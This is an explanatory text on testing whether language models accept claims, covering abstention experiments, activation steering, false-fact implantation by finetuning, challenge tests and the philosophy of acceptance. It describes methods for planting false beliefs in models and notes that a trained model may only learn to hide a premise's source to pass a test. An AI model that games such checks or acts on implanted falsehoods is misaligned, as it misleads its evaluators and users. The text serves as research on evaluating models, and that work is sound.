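The quickest commitment test gives the model a chance to withdraw its answer. After the model answers a question with "1848", the tester shows it the answer and asks whether to send it to the user or reply "I don't know" instead. This takes one extra question and works for almost any claim, but a model may send or withhold an answer for reasons that have little to do with how firmly it accepts the answer. A model trained to be cautious about medicine may withhold a dose that it would readily use in a calculation. Another may send a guess because its training rewarded helpfulness.

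A stake test penalizes the model for being wrong. Suppose the tester tells the model that it will lose 50 points for a wrong date and 5 for looking the date up. As with the phone call about the bridge, the model should skip the lookup only when its credence in 1848 is above 0.9, or above 0.99 if it would lose 500 points for a wrong date. Raising the penalty until the model starts to check shows how high the stakes can go before it stops accepting the date. But a model may ignore points, since they are only words in a prompt, so the tester should include some questions that any model can answer, such as 2 + 2, and some that no model can, such as the birthday of an invented person. A model that uses the lookup in both cases, or in neither, isn't responding to the stakes.

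A premise test comes closest to the definition of acceptance. The tester asks for the date of the treaty, turns to other subjects, and then sets a task that depends on the date without mentioning it. For example, instead of the earlier question about California, the tester could ask for a caption saying how long after the treaty the state joined the Union. If the model has memorised that California joined two years after the treaty, it may write "two years" whichever date it accepts. The tester can check for this by supplying each date in separate runs and seeing whether the caption changes. Within a single conversation, the model can reread its first answer. The test is still a fair way to tell whether the model accepts the date in that conversation, but only a fresh conversation can show whether it accepts the date outside it.

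In a challenge test, the tester asks "Are you sure?" without giving a reason for doubt. If the model then changes its answer from 1848 to 1849, the change alone doesn't show whether it had not settled on 1848 or gave up a settled claim to please the user.

A high penalty and a challenge both change the context, so a model that fails either test may still have accepted the claim beforehand, just as the lawyer accepted her client's innocence before she went to brunch. These tests measure the range of contexts in which the model accepts a claim, while the premise test shows whether it accepts the claim at all.

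### Publishing an answer or withdrawing it

The most detailed evidence concerns whether models publish or withdraw their answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared how well a model's confidence predicts whether its answer is correct with how well it predicts whether the model will later stand by that answer. The design came from experiments in which a rat uses a smell to choose between two ports, then decides how long to wait for its reward.

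In the first phase, the model answered a question and, in a separate call, rated its confidence in the answer with one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Some models also gave a number from 0 to 100. The prompts in this phase did not mention a chance to withdraw the answer. In the second phase, the model saw the question and its answer again and chose whether to show the answer to a fictitious user or abstain.

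Kumaran tested four models that answered without written reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. They answered factual questions from SimpleQA, converted to four-option multiple choice, and science questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode) answered the same questions and two harder sets. Because Qwen was tested both ways, the study covers eight configurations of seven models.

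For the models without reasoning, Kumaran also recorded the token probability of the chosen option and rescaled it to match the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions. He then calculated two AUROCs for each measure of confidence, one for telling correct answers from wrong ones and one for telling published answers from withheld ones. The gap is the second minus the first:

gap = AUROC(abstention) − AUROC(correctness).

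A positive gap means the measure predicts the model's decision better than it predicts the truth. Each measure had eight gaps, one for each of the four models on each of the two sets of questions.

| Measure of confidence | Range of gaps | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal, ten labels | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Verbal, 0 to 100 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Calibrated token probability | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.018 |

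The median for the numerical ratings excludes Gemma 4 on the science questions, where more than 98% of its ratings were 100. For the reasoning models, the gap for the ten labels was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. So when a model calls an answer "almost certain", the label is better evidence of whether the model would publish the answer than of whether the answer is right.

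The models withheld wrong answers more often than correct ones in every combination, but the difference was sometimes small. For example, Gemma 4 withheld 16.9% of its wrong answers to the SimpleQA questions and 14.1% of its correct ones.

The decision also depended heavily on the instructions. The standard version warned that some questions had no correct option, which was untrue of the SimpleQA quiz, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". When Kumaran removed the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on that quiz fell from 72% to 35%. The gaps remained, so the warning did not create them. But more than a third of all the answers changed from withheld to given, even though the model's first-phase answers were the same. A tester who reports that a model "stood by" a claim should therefore also report the instructions.

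The decision to show a user an answer measures the model's readiness to publish it. Nothing in the second phase depends on the answer, so the model never has to use it as a premise. For example, a model that publishes "1848" might still write a caption that only fits 1849.

### Whether a simple threshold explains the gap

The gap could arise even if verbal confidence were only an estimate of correctness. The invented model from the calibration table above has confidence with an AUROC of 0.76 for correctness. If it publishes every answer with a confidence of at least 0.9 and withholds the rest, every published answer has higher confidence than every withheld one, so the AUROC for abstention is 1 and the gap is +0.24. Confidence predicts the decision perfectly because the model used it to decide, but whether an answer is true depends on facts that confidence tracks only imperfectly.

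Kumaran tried to rule out this explanation by removing the part of verbal confidence that token probability could account for. In the models without reasoning, token probability predicted correctness better than verbal confidence did, so he used it to stand for the model's evidence about the answer. For each model and question set, he fitted a straight line that predicted verbal confidence from token probability and kept the remainder, the amount by which verbal confidence was above or below the line. He argued that if verbal confidence were just a noisy report of the evidence, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither correctness nor abstention.

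The remainder predicted abstention in all eight combinations (median AUROC 0.64) but barely predicted correctness (median 0.49). In several combinations, answers with a lower remainder were more likely to be correct, although the model was also more likely to withhold them. This counts against the idea that the remainder contains evidence about the truth that token probability misses. For SimpleQA, controlling for question difficulty as well made almost no difference. When Kumaran reversed the procedure and removed verbal confidence from token probability, what was left predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

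The argument is weak at one point, because the remainder would fail to predict abstention only if the noise affected the report and not the decision. In Kumaran's description of the threshold explanation, the model abstains when its verbal confidence, including the noise, falls below a threshold. Noise that lowered the confidence would therefore make abstention more likely. The remainder would then predict abstention without predicting correctness, which is the pattern he found. The analysis excludes a model that estimates the evidence separately for its report and its decision, with unrelated errors, but not one in which a single error affects both.

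Such an error would have to come from something the two separate calls share, because these models always picked the most likely token, which rules out random sampling as the cause. It might come from the wording of the question or from how the model processes its answer when rereading it. Kumaran calls the shared component "readiness to commit". Whatever its source, part of a model's reported confidence is related to its later decision but not to whether its answer is right.

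### What happened inside Gemma

Kumaran also looked for the decision in the activations of two Gemma models. Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. He recorded them just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, and trained simple classifiers on them to predict whether the answer was correct and whether the model would later withhold it.

The best AUROC for predicting the later decision was about 0.94 in Gemma 4 and 0.95 in Gemma 3, compared with 0.66 and 0.64 for correctness. Activations from the end of the question, before the answer, predicted Gemma 4's decision much less well, at 0.68, so most of the information appeared once the answer was there. The answers also fell into two fairly distinct groups on the classifier's scale. The smaller group contained 15.7% of them, close to the 15.3% that the model later withheld. This looks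 more like a choice between two states than a gradual loss of confidence, and acceptance is also all or nothing.

To test for a causal connection, Kumaran used steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it runs. He averaged Gemma 4's activations for answers with high verbal confidence, subtracted the average for answers with low verbal confidence, and removed the part that overlapped with an equivalent pattern for token probability. He then added or subtracted what remained just before the model decided whether to publish. Steering towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model withheld few answers to begin with. Steering with the pattern specific to token probability also changed the decision.

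The steering test used 200 questions and one model. Kumaran did not repeat it in Gemma 3 because the two patterns there were too similar to separate. He claims that the model's decision and the number or label it reports both draw on a common internal state, which the experiment changed. The result does not mean that the report causes the decision.

### Confidence as a cause of abstention

An earlier study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), had already steered a model's confidence. It gave four models 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options, and later the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer them all. Its token probability from the first round predicted which questions it would skip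 far better than their difficulty or subject did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when that probability was about 0.77 after calibration.

Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions to show that confidence causes abstention. The model abstained on 28.2% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence steering to 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence steering.

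It is less clear that the steering worked by changing the model's confidence in its answers. The researchers made the pattern by comparing questions on which the best answer was much more probable than the abstention option with questions on which the two were closer, so the pattern may partly represent a tendency to abstain. A further analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstention to the real answers. But because Gemma always chose the most probable option, this shift is very close to the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The experiment shows that something inside the model controls abstention and that researchers can change it, but it shows less clearly what that something is.

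The last part of the study came closer to a stake test. The researchers told the models to answer only if they were more than *T*% confident and otherwise to ask a better-informed model for advice, with *T* ranging from 0 to 100. Raising *T* made the models abstain more, as it should, but they did not apply the threshold literally. For GPT-4o, leaving aside a small effect of question difficulty, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was roughly

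*T* = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both quantities in percent. At a confidence of 80%, this gives about 46%. The model should have answered every such question when the threshold was 46%, but it abstained on half of them. Gemma 3 almost ignored the original instruction until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. A tester who uses an instructed threshold or a penalty should first find out how the model responds to it, since a model that answers when the stakes are high may simply have ignored them.

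Verbal confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after accounting for token probability, though it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran's later study builds on that finding.

### Acting against available information

Withholding an answer is an unusual action because it concerns the answer itself. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how gpt-oss-20b acted in a small world. The model received a map, made of text characters, of a nine-by-nine grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. It had to collect the key, pass through the door and reach the goal. At each step, it saw the whole map and whether it was carrying the key, wrote out its reasoning, and moved one cell left, right, up or down. The researchers collected 200 runs with 3,194 decisions.

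To compare the model's moves with its beliefs, Okcu and colleagues needed estimates of what it believed and what it wanted. They trained classifiers to read its position, and whether it had the key and had opened the door, from its activations. They estimated how much it valued each state of the world from its choices, on the assumption that it tends to move towards states it values more. The belief–action gap is then

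*R* = max over *a*′ of E[value after *a*′] − E[value after *a*],

where *a* is the move the model made, *a*′ ranges over the four possible moves, and E is the average over the states the model might be in, weighted by its estimated beliefs. Suppose the estimates say that the model is 80% sure that it has the key. Moving towards the door leads to a state worth 2 if it has the key and 0 if not, so its expected value is 1.6. Moving back towards the key's original place is worth 0.5 or 1 in those cases, which gives 0.6. A model that moves back has a gap of 1.0, and one that moves towards the door has a gap of 0.

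The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move before reasoning, and 0.268 after reasoning. On states the classifiers had not seen in training, the gap fell from 0.316 to 0.199. Reasoning apparently made the model's moves fit its beliefs better, and this was not because the beliefs became more precise. The classifiers identified the exact cell for 34.8% of these unseen states before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards.

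Much of the gap before reasoning may reflect a poor estimate of the model's values. The estimated values predicted only 29.2% of its moves correctly before reasoning, compared with about 25% for guessing among four moves, and 45.2% after reasoning. The researchers also estimated the values separately for the two conditions, so the two gaps may not be in exactly the same units. When beliefs are spread over many cells, the expected values of the moves tend to become more alike, which can reduce the gap even if the model acts no more sensibly. The study covers one model and one layout of a toy world, and the researchers say that reading information from activations is not the same as observing beliefs.

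The simplest evidence in the study doesn't depend on these estimates. In three cases, the model chose to walk into a wall, then correctly answered yes when the researchers asked whether a wall blocked that direction. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that a model can report a fact correctly when asked and still fail to use it in a choice that depends on it. The model would fail a premise test in these cases, however confident its reports were.

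### How deeply models believe implanted facts

When a model states a consequence of a true fact, it is hard to know whether the model inferred the consequence or had memorised it. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the model a false fact whose consequences it is unlikely to have read about. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used three methods. The first stated the fact persuasively in the model's instructions. The second edited the parts of the model thought to store the original fact. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on tens of thousands of generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true.

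Slocum and colleagues then measured what they call belief depth, or how closely the implanted fact behaves like something the model learned in the ordinary way. Their tests of generality are premise tests. In one, the model did practical work that depended on the fact, such as writing code for a smart oven. In another, it answered questions about the fact's consequences, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs for its ovens. In a third, it made rough estimates that depended on the fact through several steps, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. None of these tasks mentioned the baking temperature. A second model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous responses.

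Other tests measured robustness. In one, the model received a warning that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In others, it had to find the errors in a text that contained the false fact, or defend the fact for four turns against another model that pointed out contradictions.

When the instructions stated the false fact, the model often used it in its work and its estimates, but often gave it up under pressure. Editing mostly failed even the tests of generality. After training on documents, the model used the fact and usually kept it when challenged, except when it contradicted basic knowledge. Thinking for longer before answering did not consistently weaken the implanted beliefs in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model trained in the same way.

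The model that learned the fact from its instructions shows why the results of premise tests and challenge tests should be reported separately. It used 450°F as a premise, so it accepted the temperature in that context, but it stopped accepting it when someone questioned it. The form of a challenge can also affect the result. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The researchers would call this a shallow belief.

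A model can also follow a premise without presenting it as its own. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each placed in a marked part of the prompt, so that the model would treat any new fact placed there as something it knew. One of these facts was that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and a test asked for a travel itinerary suited to the capital's climate and altitude. A response counted as belief only if it followed the fact and did not mention its source. Before the training, the model often went along with such facts but almost always mentioned that they came from the prompt. On simple questions, training on 10,000 facts raised the share of responses that met both conditions from 0.09 to 0.86.

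The condition about sources is too strict for a test of acceptance. A person who says "According to the timetable, the train leaves at six" and then sets off to catch it has accepted the time. But a model that writes "On the assumption you gave me, the capital is at high altitude" may only be supposing it. The tester can distinguish acceptance from supposition by adding a choice in which the model would lose something if the supposition were false. Sutradhar and Roger also trained a version of their model by rewarding it for not mentioning the source, and they warn that it may have learned to omit the source without believing the fact more firmly. The same problem affects any commitment test that developers train a model to pass.

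### Reversing an answer under challenge

Sutradhar and Roger also tested whether their models kept a fact when a user pushed back. The user first asked what the model knew about the fact and whether it was accurate. The second message asked "Are you sure?" and said that the claim contradicted reliable sources and common knowledge. In the third, the user said they had checked authoritative references and found the opposite, and told the model to correct itself. The researchers ran 200 of these conversations, eight for each of 25 false facts. Models trained separately on documents about a single fact kept it most often. The model trained to believe whatever appeared in the marked part of the prompt kept facts more often than the original model, but it still often gave them up.

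This result shows how easily a model can abandon a premise from the prompt, but it doesn't measure how often models reverse an answer for no reason. The facts were false, so the models were right to give them up, and both challenges appealed to outside sources. The method also counted a fact as kept only if the model asserted it at the start and again after both challenges. If a model asserts a fact in 60 of 100 conversations and keeps it in 45, this measure gives 45%. A tester interested in reversals should instead report 75%, the share of the 60 conversations in which the model kept the fact.

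Even a bare "Are you sure?" carries some evidence, because people ask it more often after a mistake. Suppose users ask it after 5% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model with a credence of 0.9 in its answer should then lower it to

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.6.

When challenged, a model that was highly confident in its answer should become less sure but still prefer that answer. If its credence was only 0.8, its credence should fall to 0.4, and looking for another answer would be reasonable. A reversal is therefore more revealing when the model was highly confident. The tester can remove most of the evidence that the challenge provides against the answer by announcing in advance that every answer will receive the same challenge.

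In the grid-world study, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning and added a sentence asserting, without any argument, that its second-choice move was correct. When the model had assigned a probability below 0.7 to the move it eventually made, the added sentence changed its preferred move every time. At 0.95 or above, it did so in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases overall. So stronger preferences were harder to change, but an unsupported sentence could often change even a strong one. The model may give more weight to text that appears to be its own reasoning than to a user's doubts, so these rates probably don't carry over to ordinary challenges.

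A neutral follow-up is also useful when the challenge comes from a user. If a model changes its date in 20 of 100 conversations after "Are you sure?" and in 3 of 100 after "Please repeat the date", the challenge probably accounts for about 17 of the 20 changes. The tester should also include questions that the model gets wrong. A model that withdraws 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its correct ones is rechecking its answers when challenged, while one that withdraws 30% of each is only deferring to the user. Some reversals may be insincere, with the model still relying on the claim it withdrew. The tester could follow the reversal with a task that uses the date as a premise, which would show which date the model relies on.

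### From the tests to a verdict

The table combines three results for a claim: its wording, the confidence behind it, and how the model behaves when the claim matters. "Relies on it" means that the model passes the premise test. Publishing an answer is not enough, for the reasons given above. The tester can then use a high penalty or a challenge to see how far the acceptance extends.

| Wording | Confidence | Behaviour | Verdict |
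|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical | High | Relies on it | Accepted in the contexts tested |
| Categorical | Low | Relies on it | Accepted there, but on weak grounds |
| Categorical | Low | Does not rely on it | Guessed |
| Categorical | High | Does not rely on it | Asserted without support |
| Hedged | High or low | Relies on it without checking | Hedged but relied on |
| Hedged | High or low | Checks it or allows for error | Not accepted |

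"Asserted without support" means that nothing else the model does supports the assertion, though it may still be true. "Hedged but relied on" would apply if a model wrote "I think Nicholas Trist negotiated the treaty" and then based a whole essay on his role without checking the claim. Users should know about such cases, because the hedge suggests a caution that the model doesn't show.

In an invented example of a premise test, a tester holds 100 conversations in which a user asks for the date of the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo, and another 100 in which the user also mentions a textbook that gives 1849. After a few unrelated questions, the user asks for a caption saying how long after the treaty California joined the Union in 1850. The model gives every date without hedging.

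| Conversation | Date stated | Number | Caption says "two years" | Caption says "one year" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No textbook | 1848 | 96 | 93 | 1 | 2 |
| No textbook | 1849 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Textbook | 1848 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Textbook | 1849 | 90 | 49 | 38 | 3 |

In separate control runs, the user gives the date and asks for the same caption. The model writes "two years" in 99 of 100 runs with 1848 and "one year" in 98 of 100 runs with 1849. This shows that it can do the subtraction and that its caption depends on the date.

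Without the textbook, the model gives 1848 in 96 conversations and relies on it in 93 of them (97%), so the tester can conclude that it accepts 1848 there. With the textbook, it gives 1849 in 90 of 100 conversations, which would count as high confidence by resampling. But it relies on 1849 in only 38 of those 90 (42%). In 49 of the 90, its captions fit 1848, so it asserted 1849 without support.

In the other 38 conversations, the model may have accepted 1849, or it may choose between the dates afresh each time it needs one. A second task in the same conversations, such as asking how old a person born in 1800 was when the countries signed the treaty, would help to show which. If the model chose afresh each time, with a 42% chance of using 1849, it would use that date in both tasks in about 16 of the 90 conversations. If it had settled on one date in each conversation, it would use 1849 in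 both tasks in about 38.

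## Choosing the standard of consistency for claims and for probabilities

Once a tester knows which claims a model accepts and which it only hedges, they can check the claims for consistency. Accepted propositions should be logically consistent, meaning that they can all be true together, while credences should be probabilistically coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. A tester who applies the wrong standard will report false contradictions and miss some real ones.

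### Why the standards differ

An agent combines the propositions it accepts and uses them as premises. Suppose a model planning a museum display accepts both that the United States and Mexico signed their treaty in 1848 and that they signed it in 1849. It may place the treaty before the presidential election of November 1848 on one panel and after it on another, and at least one panel must be wrong. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every conclusion, so they give no guidance.

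Credence, by contrast, can be divided between incompatible answers. An agent with a credence of 0.8 in 1848 and 0.2 in 1849 is uncertain, and it can plan for both possibilities. But it should not give 0.8 to both years, because at most one can be right, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

Bets make this standard concrete. An agent with a credence of 0.8 in each year should think 80 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the countries signed in 1848, and for another that pays $1 if they signed in 1849. Someone who sells it both tickets receives $1.60 and pays out at most $1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a profit a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) relies on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that credences are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

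Hedged claims express credences, so those credences need only be coherent. "The countries probably signed in 1848" and "They possibly signed in 1849" don't conflict, because credences of 0.8 and 0.2 fit both. A program that deleted the hedges before comparing the claims would report a contradiction. But if "probably" means a probability above one half, "The countries probably signed in 1848" does conflict with "They probably signed in 1849."

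The same confusion can arise with larger sets of statements. Suppose an exam will contain exactly one essay question, on the treaty, the gold rush or California's admission, and a model says of each topic that it probably won't come up. If the model gives each topic a one-third chance of coming up, all three statements are reasonable. Without the word "probably", they could not all be true.

Sometimes a model states flatly that the countries signed in 1848 and elsewhere writes that they may have signed in 1849. Both statements are consistent with a credence of 0.97 that they signed in 1848. If the model relies on 1848 in one conversation and allows for 1849 in another, it treats the date as settled only in the first, but it hasn't accepted contradictory dates.

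### The lottery and the preface

Henry Kyburg showed in 1961 that an agent that accepts every proposition with a credence at or above some threshold can end up accepting an inconsistent set. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and a fair lottery has 20 tickets, exactly one of which will win. Each ticket has a 0.95 probability of losing, so the agent accepts of each ticket that it will lose. It also accepts that one of them will win, because the rules guarantee it. These 21 propositions can't all be true. Kyburg (2013) points out in *Probabilistic Acceptance* that a higher threshold only requires a larger lottery. At 0.999, a lottery with 1,000 tickets has the same result.

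The paradox is stronger if acceptance is closed under conjunction, meaning that an agent that accepts p and accepts q also accepts "p and q". The agent would then come to accept that every ticket will lose, by combining the claims about the tickets one at a time, although its credence in that is 0.

The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, concerns an author who stands by every claim in her book but admits in the preface that some of them must be wrong. Suppose the claims are independent and her credence in each is 0.95. If the book contains ten claims, the probability that they are all true is about 0.60, as it was for the ten-claim answer with a general disclaimer. If her threshold for acceptance is 0.95, she accepts each claim but not the conjunction of all ten. She also doesn't accept that at least one is false, because her credence in that is about 0.40. With 59 claims,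 the probability that they are all true falls just below 0.05, so she accepts every claim and also accepts that at least one is false.

Many people find it odd to accept that a particular lottery ticket will lose, but the author's attitude seems sensible. Silva's *The Lockean Thesis* describes a version in which a person has 1,000 well-supported memories of what he did last year and knows that his memory is imperfect.

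### Giving up closure under conjunction

Kyburg himself keeps the threshold and gives up closure. He distinguishes strong inconsistency, in which an agent accepts a single self-contradictory statement such as "It is raining and it is not raining", from weak inconsistency, in which it accepts several statements that can't all be true. An agent that accepts only what is highly probable is never strongly inconsistent, because a self-contradictory statement has probability 0.

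Kyburg thinks weak inconsistency is often harmless, and his example is scientific measurement. A scientist can be sure that each of her measurements is accurate to within three standard deviations, and also sure that among a thousand or so, at least one is not. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability that at least one of a thousand measurements falls outside that range is about 0.93. She has no reason to reject any particular measurement, so she can't resolve the inconsistency in the usual way, by finding the faulty statement and removing it.

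Foley, who named the Lockean thesis, also gives up closure. The strongest reason to give it up is that small risks add up. In Silva's example, 12 independent claims that each have a probability of 0.9 have a probability of only about 0.28 of all being true, so closure would make an agent who accepts each claim also accept their conjunction, which is much more likely to be false than true.

Premises are useful mainly because an agent can combine them. Kyburg therefore allows a limited form of closure. If an agent has a credence of at least 1 − ε in each of *k* premises, its credence in their conjunction, and in anything that follows from them, should be at least 1 − *k*ε, even if the premises aren't independent. For example, a conclusion from four premises at 0.95 has a probability of at least 0.80. The agent can still reason from what it accepts if it keeps track of how many uncertain premises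 it has used. This is weaker than Cohen's view, on which accepting some premises commits a person to whatever he can see follows from them.

### Restricting what an agent accepts

Other philosophers, several of whose proposals Kyburg discusses, still require consistency but restrict what an agent may accept. Keith Lehrer would let an agent accept a claim only if it is more probable than every competing claim. In a fair lottery, all tickets have the same chance, so the agent accepts nothing about any individual ticket. But if each of 100 tickets has a very slightly better chance than the one before, the agent can accept that ticket 1 will lose, then that ticket 2 will lose, and so on through ticket 99. It then accepts that ticket 100 will win, although the chance of that may be little more than 1 in 100.

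John Pollock rejects the claims about lottery tickets but not the claims in the author's book, because if one ticket loses, the others become more likely to win. Kyburg replies that the tickets in many state and provincial lotteries are independent, and that the paradox arises there too.

An agent could also consider claims one at a time, accepting each probable claim unless it contradicts those already accepted. In the 20-ticket lottery, it would accept that the first 19 tickets it considered would lose and conclude that the last would win. Choh Man Teng's version avoids this by recalculating the probabilities after each acceptance. After the agent accepts that the first of the 20 tickets will lose, the probability that the next will lose is 18/19, or about 0.947, which is below the threshold, so it stops. With 1,000 tickets, however, it would accept that the first 981 would lose. Those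 claims are consistent, but the probability that they are all true is 0.019.

The order in which the agent considers the tickets also affects what it accepts. A language model that adjusted each answer to fit its earlier ones would have the same problem, because the order of the tester's questions would affect what it accepted.

Sometimes a threshold produces a closed and consistent set without any extra rule. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (Flaminio, Godo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens exactly when one accepted proposition entails all the others, and each possibility it leaves open is more probable than all the possibilities it excludes combined.

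For example, suppose an agent's credences for the year of the treaty are 0.80 for 1848, 0.15 for 1849 and 0.05 for 1847. With a threshold of 0.9, the strongest proposition it accepts is "1848 or 1849". Each of those years is more probable than the excluded 1847, and the set of accepted propositions is closed. With a threshold of 0.85, the agent accepts "1848 or 1849" and "1848 or 1847" but not "1848", which follows from the two together, so the set isn't closed. With a threshold of 0.8, it also accepts "1848", and the set is closed again.

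The result also depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. If it splits 1849 into 12 equally likely months, each has a probability of 0.0125, which is less than the 0.05 for 1847, and the set accepted at the 0.9 threshold is no longer closed. It would be strange if the agent's right to combine its premises depended on whether it had thought about months. In the fair lottery with 20 tickets, the set is closed only if the threshold is above 0.95, and then the agent accepts only what is certain about the draw.

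### Letting the threshold vary

The threshold can also vary with context. Kyburg relates it to the stakes. If the possible gains and losses from an agent's decisions never differ by more than a factor of three, a probability of 0.75 is as good as certainty, because no choice depends on the difference. Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, derives the threshold from the value of true beliefs. If a true belief has value T, a false one has a negative value F, and having no belief has value 0, then believing p has positive expected value when the credence in p is above −F/(T − F). With T = 1 and F = −2, the threshold is 2/3. The calculation is the same as for the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, with believing in place of answering.

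Dorst lets T and F vary with the proposition and the question. Suppose Steve has 480 tickets in a lottery of 1,000, and each of 520 other people has one. Asked "Who do you think will win?", a person may naturally answer "Steve". Asked "Do you think Steve will win or lose?", the same person may say that he will lose. In Dorst's explanation, naming the wrong winner is a less serious error when answering the first question, which lowers the threshold for "Steve will win" below 0.48. He also requires that, in any one context, the thresholds for p and not-p add up to more than 1, so nobody can rationally believe both together.

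A model might therefore name Steve as the winner in one conversation and predict in another that he will lose, without changing its credence. But Dorst describes beliefs of this kind as best guesses, and allows that people may rely on a different attitude when they reason. To find out whether the model accepts either answer, the tester would need a premise test, such as asking it to draft a press release about the result.

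Varying the threshold doesn't remove the lottery paradox, because for any threshold below 1, some lottery is large enough to produce it. But varying the threshold can make combining premises safer. For example, an agent that relies on ten premises and wants at most a 5% risk that any of them is false could require a credence of 0.995 in each.

### The smallest excusable contradiction

A tester doesn't have to choose between these responses to decide whether uncertainty could excuse a contradiction. Suppose a coherent agent has credences *c*₁ to *c*ₙ in *n* propositions that can't all be true. At least one of them must be false, so its credences that each is false must add up to at least 1:

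(1 − *c*₁) + (1 − *c*₂) + … + (1 − *c*ₙ) ≥ 1.

If it accepts only propositions in which its credence is at least *t*, each term is at most 1 − *t*. Therefore *n*(1 − *t*) ≥ 1, and

*n* ≥ 1/(1 − *t*).

Kyburg reaches the same limit by asking how many premises it takes to derive a contradiction.

| Threshold *t* | Smallest inconsistent set a coherent agent can accept |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 claims |
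| 0.90 | 10 claims |
| 0.95 | 20 claims |
| 0.99 | 100 claims |
| 0.999 | 1,000 claims |

The 20-ticket lottery reaches the limit for a threshold of 0.95, if we take the rules for granted and count only the claims about tickets. With any threshold above one half, an inconsistent set of accepted claims must have more than two members, so uncertainty never excuses accepting both p and not-p. Even if the thresholds differ between contexts, an agent with the same evidence in both can't accept p in one and not-p in the other when both thresholds are above one half, because its credences in p and not-p add up to 1. Accepting both was possible in the example of Steve only because one threshold was below one half.

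The tester should count the claims needed to produce the contradiction, not all the claims in the text. Suppose a model writes a book containing 2,000 claims and dates a treaty to 1848 on page 10 but to 1849 on page 200. Only two claims are needed to produce this contradiction, so the book's length doesn't excuse it. In the lottery, the contradiction needs the claim about every ticket, since removing any one of them makes the rest consistent.

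If the tester has confidence scores, adding up the model's doubts gives a more precise test. Suppose a model accepts that the countries signed in 1848, that California joined the Union in 1850, and that California joined one year after the signing. These three claims can't all be true, so the credences are coherent only if the doubts add up to at least 1. If the model's credences are 0.95, 0.98 and 0.90, its doubts add up to 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.17, so the credences are incoherent. A sum of 1 or more would not prove that they were coherent.

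Even when a large inconsistent set of claims is excusable, at least one of the claims is false, so anyone who relies on all of them will rely on a falsehood. The rule also describes what a coherent agent could accept. To find out whether a model is coherent, the tester has to compare its credences in related claims.

### Betting against a forecaster

Forecasts are useful here because models state them as probabilities, and a tester can check their coherence before anyone knows the outcomes. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed this kind of evaluation and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed even simple checks such as negation. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to ten checks with a common measure of violation. Four of the checks are below, with invented forecasts that fail them. F(P) is the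 forecast for P, and F(Q | P) is the forecast for Q if P happens.

| Check | Condition | Forecasts that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not-P) = 1 | 0.7 for P, 0.5 for not-P |
| Conjunction | F(P and Q) is at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q), and at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 | 0.7 for P, 0.6 for Q, 0.65 for both |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q \| P) = F(P and Q) | 0.5 for P, 0.4 for Q given P, 0.3 for both |
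| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P \| Q) F(Q) + F(P \| not-Q) (1 − F(Q)) | 0.5 for Q, 0.8 for P given Q, 0.4 for P given not-Q, 0.7 for P |

Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Any incoherence would allow unlimited profit if the forecaster offered unlimited bets at fixed prices, so Paleka and colleagues imagine a market in which the price moves as the trader bets. A trader who moves the probability of an answer from *a* to *b* earns ln *b* − ln *a* dollars if that answer turns out to be true, which is a loss if *b* is lower than *a*.

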